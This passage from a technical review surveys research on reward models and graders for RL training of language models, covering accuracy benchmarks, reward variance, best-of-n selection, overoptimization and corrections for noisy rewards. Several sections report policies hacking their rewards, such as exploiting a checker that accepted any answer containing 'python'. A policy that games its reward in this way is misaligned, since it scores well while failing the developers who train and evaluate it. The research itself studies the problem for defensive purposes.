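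Among the nine better matched reward models, accuracy made almost no difference to the trained policy. Their RewardBench 2 scores spanned nearly 19 points, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy scored 60.7 and came from the reward model with the second-lowest RewardBench 2 score of the nine.

The correlation between accuracy and policy quality therefore depends heavily on which reward models it includes. Calculated from the published scores, it looks like this:

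| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | +0.72 |
| Matched only | 12 | +0.88 |
| Matched, scoring at least 49.8% | 9 | −0.26 |
| All, scoring at least 49.8% | 14 | −0.72 |

The narrower range of scores among the nine models does not fully explain the drop in correlation from 0.88 to −0.26. If policy quality rose linearly with accuracy, with constant scatter, the correlation among the nine would be about 0.50. The 95% interval for the observed correlation is wide because there are only nine models, but it runs from −0.79 to +0.49, just below that value. A real plateau is therefore the likelier explanation, although we cannot tell from these data whether higher accuracy helps slightly or hurts slightly.

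In Lv and colleagues' experiment on open-ended requests, too, increasing the reward model's accuracy helped much less above 75% than below it, though accuracy may not have been the only cause.

The correlation of −0.72 comes from the mismatched models. The three reward models with the highest scores on RewardBench 2 trained policies that barely improved, and lowering the KL weight to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share a base model and differ only in their later training, so models can be a poor match even when they have the same base. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. All 17 runs started from the same policy, so they do not show whether the Llama-based reward models would have done better with a Llama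 policy.

Good results in best-of-n sampling do not guarantee good results in training either. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the same Tulu model, on tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In the PPO comparison of 17 reward models, the three based on Llama chose better answers than any of the other 14, but they trained worse policies than the ten strongest matched models did, except for one tie.

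Malik and colleagues also ran the 17 reward models on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues released in 2024. PPE tests whether a reward model agrees with people's votes between chatbot answers, and separately whether it distinguishes right from wrong answers to questions from five existing benchmarks. Across all 17 models, agreement with human votes correlated with the PPO results at 0.89, compared with 0.72 for RewardBench 2, but the two worst reward models account for most of that correlation. Among the nine better matched models, the correlation was 0.12 for human votes and −0.44 for correctness. Correlations on these nine were also negative for the original RewardBench (−0.10) and another benchmark, RM-Bench (−0.32).

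### Judges with an answer key

The graders in these experiments had no answer key, but Yan and colleagues tested whether their accuracy matters when graders have one. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath-103K, a large set of difficult mathematics problems, using groups of 16 answers. Four language models and the rule-based checker math-verify served as graders in separate runs. The researchers tracked the policy's accuracy on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and Minerva Math.

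| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| math-verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |

Gupta and Joshi summarize the outcome as a dividing line between graders with an accuracy of 81% or less, which pushed the policy below its starting point, and graders at 92% or more, which improved it. Yan and colleagues describe their results less precisely, reporting clear gains with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B and saying that weaker graders "may even degrade the model's capability". The experiment supports a link between higher grader accuracy and better policies, but it cannot locate a threshold because no grader scored between 81.1% and 92.0%.

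Accuracy alone would also not easily explain a decline with Qwen3-1.7B as the judge. Its 81.1% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62, and at that level random errors should only slow learning. A decline would therefore mean that either the judge made systematic errors that training amplified, or its J was much lower on this policy's answers than on the benchmark's. Yan and colleagues blame biased rewards but did not measure the judges' errors during training.

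A similar pattern appeared without reinforcement learning. Graders filtered 64 sampled answers to each problem in two mathematics training sets, and Llama-3.1-8B was then fine-tuned on the answers that passed. Filtering with gpt-oss-20b consistently gave better results on three tests than filtering with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 73.1% on VerifyBench.

A large difference in benchmark accuracy can also have a small effect on the trained policy. xVerify is a family of language models that specialize in comparing answers with a key. Its three sizes score between 82.5% and 92.0% on VerifyBench, compared with 67.0% for math-verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of math-verify as the reward improved a policy by only 0.8 points.

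One likely reason is that much of xVerify's advantage lies outside ordinary mathematics. On VerifyBench's multiple-choice questions, math-verify is right 55.0% of the time and xVerify at least 88.8%. On numerical answers, math-verify is right 85.6% of the time, better than the smallest xVerify model and only about eight points behind the largest. A developer training on problems with numerical answers would therefore gain much less from xVerify than the overall scores suggest. The policy can also adapt to a strict checker. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their answers in the box that math-verify looks for, which would remove some of its false rejections.

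### Nearly equal accuracy, different policies

The plateau could mean that any adequate reward model will do, but a more recent experiment shows that the choice can still matter a great deal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two AI judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. RRM-32B is a specialized reward model, and Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model. Their accuracies on three benchmarks were almost identical:

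| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE (human votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |

The RewardBench 2 figures here come from comparing pairs, so chance is 50% and they can't be compared with the four-answer scores above. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each judge under the same settings and regularly tested it on general questions, science and mathematics, code, and instruction following. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on these tests. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. They attribute the difference to how often each judge chose the right answer for a bad reason.

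Across the judges used for training, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and the final performance of the policy trained with it was 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 on the three benchmarks. Even at 0.38, differences in accuracy would account for only about 14% of the variation in policy quality.

The narrow range of scores is probably part of the reason. Lai and colleagues tested 20 judges, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-5, and all of them scored between 72.5% and 79.9% on HelpSteer3. On the human votes from PPE, Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.7%, below Qwen3-14B. People often disagree about which answer is better, so some of the differences in these scores may reflect the voters' tastes and mistakes more than the judges' ability.

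A judge with lower benchmark accuracy can even train a better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an AI judge that scored answers against a checklist of requirements was less accurate on RewardBench than specialized reward models, yet trained better policies. RewardBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, which is a different task from checking one answer against a list of requirements for its prompt, so it may miss what made the checklist useful.

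### Accuracy on hard items

A benchmark restricted to hard items might predict training results better, because easy pairs do little to identify the best reward model when nearly all models rank them correctly. The closest test of this comes from Wen and colleagues, who calculated accuracy separately for each category of RewardBench. The benchmark has two sets of chat pairs, and the one called Chat Hard is more difficult. The table shows the rank correlation between accuracy on each set and the results of PPO training, for each kind of prompt used to test the policy.

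| Policy tested on | Accuracy on Chat | Accuracy on Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Chat Hard | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Code | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Safety | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Accuracy on the harder set was the better predictor every time, and the same was true for best-of-n sampling. Some of the differences are about as large as the margins of error, and the five rows are not independent because they use the same ten reward models. Accuracy on the safety pairs predicted PPO results slightly better than accuracy on Chat Hard did in all five rows, so difficulty is not the only thing that matters.

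In the same study, benchmark accuracy was a less reliable predictor for mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with mathematics results in best-of-n sampling, but at only 0.15 after PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO because one policy learns from all of them, and a benchmark of mathematics pairs cannot measure this interaction.

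Other attempts to use harder items have barely changed the ranking of graders. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because they have to beat three wrong answers instead of one. But the correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.97 across the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment and about 0.90 among the nine better matched ones, so the harder benchmark could not have predicted training results much better than the easier one. VerifyBench-Hard also ranks Yan and colleagues' four language-model judges in the same order as VerifyBench. Only math-verify moves relative to them, rising from fourth to second, and the researchers do not discuss whether it trained the policy better or worse than the judges did.

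Another approach is to weight errors by how much they should affect training. Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy this way, using their theory of which errors can harm a given starting policy. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the adjusted measures usually correlated better with training results than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. Because the adjustment depends on the policy, the same reward model can get different scores for developers who start from different policies.

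A benchmark can also test something closer to the reward model's intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which measures how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. This advantage may not hold for policies trained for other purposes, such as solving mathematics problems.

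None of these studies measured grader accuracy only on prompts that the policy rarely solves and then trained policies on those prompts. "Hard" in Chat Hard and VerifyBench-Hard means hard for the grader, and a policy may often answer such prompts correctly. Developers would have to measure grader accuracy on prompts with low pass rates themselves, using correct and incorrect answers from their own policy where they can get them.

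Predicting the trained policy from benchmark accuracy is difficult when the grader is close to chance and the test set is small. Distinguishing a pairwise accuracy of 55% from chance by two standard errors takes about 400 independent pairs, but RewardBench 2 has only 183 mathematics prompts. If a grader ranks 54% of 200 pairs correctly, the 95% interval is about 47% to 61%, so even the sign of J is uncertain.

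## Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but only one trained a policy that kept improving. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart two scores are, and it depends on which answers are in the test. It also gives almost no weight to the few highest-scoring answers, which training comes to favor.

### How far apart the scores are

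Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time and wrongly 80% of the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models put these kinds of answer in the same, correct order:

| Answer | Share of answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | 80% | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Gibberish | almost none | 0 | 0 |
| Reward variance | | 0.1024 | 0.0004 |

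Both have a pairwise accuracy of 100%, but their *reward variance* differs by a factor of 256. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define this quantity for a given prompt and policy as

$$\text{Var}(r) = E\big[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

where y and y′ are independent answers from the policy and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Model B separates gibberish from everything else, but that adds nothing to the variance because this policy doesn't write gibberish. For a policy that often did, model B's variance would be high.

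Replicator dynamics, the simplified picture of training used earlier, shows why the spread matters. In that picture, the average true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}E[r^*] = \text{Cov}(r, r^*) = \rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_{r^*}$$

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward over the policy's answers, and the σ's are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Pairwise accuracy is closely related to ρ but is unaffected by σ_r. Here ρ is 1 for both models, while σ_r is 0.32 for model A and 0.02 for model B, so the policy learns 16 times more slowly from B.

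Razin and colleagues proved a more general result for language models, assuming exact gradients and very small steps. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, training needs at least a time proportional to

$$v^{-1/3}$$

where v is the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. An eightfold drop in variance doubles the minimum time, and the 256-fold drop from model A to model B raises it 6.3 times. Low variance makes the gradient small, and it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the policy can't quickly reach a region where learning is faster.

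GRPO, however, normalizes rewards by each group's standard deviation, so models A and B produce identical advantages in a group of correct and wrong answers. Model B's small gap then matters only if its scores are also noisy. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, model B would rank a correct answer above a wrong one only 76% of the time, while model A would almost never misrank them.

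### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Razin and colleagues also proved that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly from one that is nearly always wrong. The proof uses a policy with a separate adjustable score for every possible answer. The perfect model ranks all the answers correctly, but their rewards all lie within an interval of width 1/T. The time needed for a given improvement then grows at least in proportion to T, which can be arbitrarily large.

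The inaccurate reward model gives one very good answer a reward of 1 and all the others rewards near zero, in reverse order of quality. With 1,000 possible answers there are 499,500 pairs, and the model correctly ranks at most the 999 that include the good answer, so its accuracy is at most 0.2%. The policy still learns quickly because only a very good answer gets a high reward. The time needed is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the good answer's starting probability, so learning can still be slow on a prompt the policy almost never solves.

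In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs of the policy's own answers and pairs of answers from the dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. They put all the rewards on a common overall scale.

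| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy's answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy's answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
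| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken true reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one learned model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned models leveled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

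After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The experiment included only about half a dozen reward models, and the negative correlations are largely due to the deliberate inclusion of one that was perfectly accurate but had low variance. In three variations of the experiment, with a smaller policy, different preparatory training or a different stand-in for the true reward, the correlation between variance and true gain was only 0.26 to 0.41.

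Shrinking the scores on half the prompts also nearly removes those prompts from training, which makes the slow learning less surprising. The training used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, and this would have largely restored the missing signal. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with publicly available reward models, but not with this one.

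Multiplying all the rewards by a constant magnifies the noise along with the signal, as a higher learning rate does. In preliminary tests, this scaling did not change which reward models trained policies faster.

### High variance does not rescue a poor grader

Razin and colleagues trained several policies on four public reward models. Their experiments show what happens when variance is high and accuracy is low. The table lists each reward model's RewardBench score and the gain in true reward for three policies of about a billion parameters each.

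| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy did best with a different reward model, although the top two for Pythia were within the margin of error. For all three policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in its own score. On Pythia, that gain was 0.474, but the true reward rose by only 0.108, the smallest increase among the four reward models. RM-Gemma-2B was 64% accurate on Pythia's answers, compared with about 70% for the others. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance on Pythia and gave the best result with both RLOO and GRPO. Among ordinary reward models, then, higher variance does not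 reliably produce a better policy, even if too little variance prevents learning.

A near-chance grader's rewards can vary as much as any grader's and still teach the policy very little. A grader that accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones accepts about half of everything, so its reward variance is close to 0.25, the maximum for accept-or-reject scores. At a pass rate of 20%, differences in correctness account for only 0.6% of that variance. If ρ, the correlation between reward and correctness, is negative, higher reward variance makes the policy lose accuracy faster.

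The theorem about the nearly always wrong reward model also gives little reason to trust a weak one. That model trains a policy well because its creators knew which answers were good and gave one of them the highest reward. Someone whose reward model ranks 55% of pairs correctly can't be sure that the answers it scores highest are good.

### Which pairs are in the test

The table for Pythia-2.8B also shows that testing a reward model on other models' answers can be misleading. The reward model trained only on the dataset's answers was the most accurate of the five on such answers, at 76.2%, but the least accurate on the policy's own answers, at 58.7%. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

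Even with a fixed set of prompts, a grader's measured accuracy can change with the mix of wrong answers. The grader in the earlier example with three kinds of answer ranked correct answers above plainly wrong ones 65% of the time and above plausible wrong ones 45% of the time. It would score 63% on a benchmark where 90% of the wrong answers were plainly wrong and the rest were plausible, but 45%, which is below chance, on a policy whose wrong answers were all plausible. Wrong answers collected from older or weaker models are likely to include too many plainly wrong ones.

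Wen and colleagues, however, gained little by drawing the test answers from the policy's own starting model. This is probably because their reward models differed mainly in random label errors, which should lower accuracy similarly on any model's answers. Razin and colleagues' reward models were trained on different kinds of answers, so the choice of test answers mattered more.

The quality of the test answers did matter in Wen and colleagues' experiments. They ranked many answers to each prompt by the stand-in for the true reward, then built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted the results of PPO when the better answer in each pair came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. For best-of-n sampling, pairs from the middle and the bottom worked better. PPO moves a policy further than best-of-n sampling does, so its answers end up near the top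 of the ranking, where the reward model has to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. On a hard prompt, the top of the ranking may contain answers that the starting policy almost never writes, and a test set sampled from that policy would miss them.

### Errors that hardly affect the update

Some ranking errors have little effect on the policy. The adjusted measure from Shang and colleagues, *harm-aware* accuracy, does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy's average is 0.5 and the reward model gives a better answer 0.2 and a worse one 0.3. This is an error under ordinary accuracy, but neither answer gets a positive advantage, so training does not directly reinforce the worse one.

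The tests covered 13 reward models and four policies of one to three billion parameters. The measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on pairs from the training prompts.

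The forgiving rule has a weakness on hard prompts. If the better answer in the example is the only correct one, a score of 0.2 means that training suppresses it whenever it appears, yet harm-aware accuracy still counts the pair as a success. Shang and colleagues' theory treats a low score as harmless only if the answer isn't among the best possible. Harm-aware accuracy can't include this condition, because a dataset of ranked pairs doesn't show whether the better answer is excellent or merely less bad.

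Their guarantee that errors on rare answers stay harmless holds only if those answers' starting probability is below a threshold. The threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so errors that are harmless in a short run may become harmful in a longer one.

### Picking the best of many answers

Training repeatedly favors the answers with the highest scores. Best-of-n sampling does something similar in one step, and the effect of a grader's errors is easier to calculate there. Suppose the true and proxy scores of a policy's answers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. For two random answers, the differences in true and proxy score are also normal with correlation ρ, and the grader ranks the pair correctly if the two differences have the same sign. The probability of that is

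$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

so ρ = sin(π(accuracy − ½)). An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16.

The highest of 64 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 64 is therefore, on average, 2.34 standard deviations above the mean by that score, but only ρ × 2.34 standard deviations above the mean in true quality. The rest is error that happened to be favorable. This is regression to the mean, also called regressional Goodhart in this setting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

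| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | True gain from best of 64 | KL needed for a true gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.37 | 20.4 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.72 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.66 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 2.23 | 0.55 |

The gains are in standard deviations of true quality. The answer the 55% grader picks from 64 is on average worse than the one a perfect grader would pick from two, which would be 0.56 above the mean. Sampling 1,000 answers would raise the 55% grader's gain only to 0.51.

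The last column applies the same idea to training. KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty restrains, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For normal scores, the policy that gets the most proxy reward out of a given KL divergence gains

$$\rho\,\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

in true quality. To make the same true gain, a policy trained with the 55% grader has to move 37 times as far, measured by KL, as one trained with the 90% grader. Razin and colleagues saw the same tendency in their runs. For a given true reward, policies trained on more accurate rewards had moved less.

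In this model, a weak grader is inefficient but never harmful, because the true gain keeps rising as selection gets stronger. Wen and colleagues used similar assumptions to derive how accuracy and overoptimization should be related, then compared the result with their trained policies. Reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently, so the assumptions must fail in some way that accuracy doesn't capture.

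### Overoptimization

*Overoptimization* means raising the proxy reward until the true reward begins to fall. The standard early measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. It labeled the data for training smaller proxy models. The researchers then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from their starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

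$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict the gold score a proxy of a given size would reach.

The measured curve bends downward, whereas normal, independent errors would give a straight line in d. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero when d is e times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before training, though its proxy reward may still be rising.

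Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. Such methods are known to exploit answer length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

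This problem is worse with a near-chance grader. A policy trained on one has to move much further for the same true gain, so it is more likely to reach the region where the curve bends before it has improved much.

### Rare but very large errors

One possible cause of a decline is a small number of answers that the grader overrates enormously. Suppose a grader measures quality exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 gets a huge bonus that has nothing to do with quality and varies widely in size. Only 0.2% of pairs contain such an answer, and the grader ranks half of those correctly by luck, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.9%. Compare it with the 55% grader whose errors are normal:

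| Answers to choose from | True gain, 55% accuracy, normal errors | True gain, 99.9% accuracy, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.37 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

With 64 answers, the accurate grader is far better. With 10,000, the set almost certainly includes an answer with a bonus, and the grader picks the answer with the largest bonus, even though its quality is no better than average.

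*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* reward errors, whose probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential. It proves that if such errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no more true reward than it had. A KL penalty cannot rule these policies out, because the penalty for making an answer more likely grows only with the logarithm of the increase, while the answer's proxy reward can be far higher.

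For example, suppose one answer in a million has a score of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.08. If one answer in a billion has a score of 100,000, raising its probability to 0.01% also adds 10, but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.001. The same gain in average reward requires less KL divergence when it comes from rarer, higher-scoring answers.

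The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best sequence they found, used 1% of the time, would have raised a policy's average reward by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Scores on random text were ambiguous, and a stronger search might find sequences that Starling overrates more.

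Bounded rewards, such as the accept-or-reject scores common in GRPO, cannot have heavy tails, but policies can still hack them. The checker that accepted anything containing "python" never gave a reward above 1, yet it ruined two policies. Kwa and colleagues add that capping a reward can distort it if the true stakes are unbounded, as with a trading program's profits.

If errors are not heavy-tailed and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that true reward declined. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because the errors in those reward models depended on quality, so the answers with the largest errors tended to be bad.

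Errors can depend on quality without favoring bad answers on average. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The grader is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the mean, and for the rest it adds a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A score above 5 can come from an exceptional answer or from a middling one with a large positive error, and the second is more than 10,000 times as common. As selection gets stronger, the gain in true quality levels off at one standard deviation, not at zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better middling answers need a smaller error to reach a high score.

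This grader ranks about 70% of random pairs correctly. A grader with the same accuracy and independent, normally distributed errors would have a correlation of 0.59 with true quality. With that grader, true quality would keep rising however hard a developer selected for high scores.

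## Correcting, down-weighting or dropping prompts with unreliable rewards

A developer who has to train with a weak grader can rescale the rewards so that they are right on average, but this requires knowing the grader's error rates and doesn't remove the noise. Giving unreliable prompts less weight, or dropping them, therefore often makes better use of the same number of answers. However, the developer has to identify those prompts, and the policy learns little from them.

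### Correcting the reward

Random grading errors give a wrong answer an average reward of FPR and a correct one FPR + J, so subtracting the FPR and dividing by J brings these averages to 0 and 1:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

El Mansouri and colleagues adapted this correction from earlier work on training classifiers with wrong labels. If a grader accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, the correction sets the reward to +5.5 for an acceptance and −4.5 for a rejection. A correct answer gets +5.5 in 55% of cases and −4.5 in the rest, so its average reward is 1. The average for a wrong answer is 0, though every individual reward is far from both averages.

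Dividing by J multiplies the variance of the grading errors by 1/J²:

$$\text{Var}(\hat r\mid r^*) = \frac{\text{Var}(r\mid r^*)}{J^2}$$

For the 55/45 grader, the variance of the corrected reward is 0.2475/0.01, or about 25, so its standard deviation is about 5 around a true value of 0 or 1. For a 75/25 grader, with J = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.87. The correction enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor, so distinguishing a good approach from a bad one still takes as many answers as before.

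In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's mean already cancels the FPR, so dividing the old advantages by J gives the corrected ones. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so their correction multiplied every advantage by the same constant, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty.

They tested it on GSM8K with randomly flipped rewards. Final accuracy with the correction, and the gain over uncorrected rewards, were:

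| J | Qwen3-0.6B | Gain in points | Llama-3.2-1B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no flips) | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.7 | 71.2% | 1.8 | 71.0% | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 70.6% | 4.7 | 68.5% | 15.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 6.1 | 54.7% | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 56.3% | 8.0 | 38.5% | 3.6 |

At J = 0.1, the corrected runs still finished 18 and 27 points behind the clean ones. At J = 0.7 and 0.5, the corrected Llama runs finished ahead of the clean run. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest this is a regularizing effect, but it could also be luck, because the corrected rewards contain no information that the true rewards lack. An uncorrected run with the learning rate multiplied by 1/J would show how much of the gain comes from larger steps alone.

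They also converted the scores of real reward models to accept-or-reject verdicts and corrected those. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and made half of the reference answers wrong by changing numbers or, for code, adding bugs. On these answers, the two mathematics reward models had J of about 0.46 and 0.59, and the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K. A reward model for code had a J of about 0.24, and the correction added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other. Answers with altered numbers may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes, so J was probably lower during training than these estimates.

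### Why normalization cancels the correction

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which undoes the correction. Suppose the 55/45 grader accepts one of four answers. The raw rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1.73 for the accepted answer and −0.58 for the others. The corrected rewards are 5.5, −4.5, −4.5 and −4.5, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 4.33, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. Any correction that only adds a constant and multiplies by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. A negative J would reverse their signs, which is useful only if the developer is sure that the grader is misleading.

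The developer therefore has to apply the correction after normalization or normalize by something else. El Mansouri and colleagues normalize by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. To get it, they take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that grading errors should have added. In their GRPO runs with two real reward models, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other.

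They also ran GRPO with the correction but ordinary normalization, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with the first grader. They take this as evidence that the correction needs the adjusted normalization. But by their algebra, the two runs had the same advantages, so the 3.7-point difference must come from chance or implementation details. That difference is larger than either gain from the full method.

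The adjusted normalization breaks down in small groups when the grader is near chance. At a pass rate of 5%, the true rewards have a variance of 0.05, while the corrected rewards of the 55/45 grader have a variance of 24.80, of which 24.75 is noise. The method has to estimate the remaining 0.05 from one group of answers. If the grader accepts four answers out of eight, the estimate is 3.8. If it accepts two, the estimate is −3.3, which the algorithm replaces with a small positive number, and the advantages in that group become enormous.

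Estimating J also takes more labeled answers near chance. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the number needed for a given relative accuracy grows as 1/J². For 95% confidence that the estimate is within a quarter of the true value, their bound requires about 560 correct and 560 wrong answers at J = 0.5, and about 14,000 of each at J = 0.1. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 3,000 of each at J = 0.1.

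Gupta and Joshi describe two corrections that Cai and colleagues proposed in 2025 and applied after normalization. The *backward* correction needs both error rates and, like the formula above, becomes noisy as J shrinks. The *forward* correction needs only the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, because r − TPR averages zero for a correct answer and −J for a wrong one, whatever the FPR. The forward correction doesn't divide by J, so it neither magnifies the noise nor restores the size of the signal.

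Cai and colleagues estimated the false-rejection rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. When they made the checker reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Wrong answer keys

These corrections fail when the errors come from wrong answer keys that match the policy's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang replaced half of their keys with such mistakes and gave the forward correction the true error rates, which a developer would not normally know. Neither the forward correction nor four other variants, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, consistently beat plain GRPO with the same keys, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct keys. On the database questions with real annotation errors,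 the forward correction again did not help consistently, and it made one model clearly worse.

The reason is that one pair of error rates can't describe both halves of the data. Suppose J is 1 on problems with correct keys and −0.3 on problems with wrong ones, for an average of 0.35. Dividing by 0.35 turns these into +2.9 and −0.86. The helpful updates from correct keys and the harmful ones from wrong keys both grow by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Reversing the harm would require a separate J for each problem, but a developer who knew which keys were wrong could simply remove those problems.

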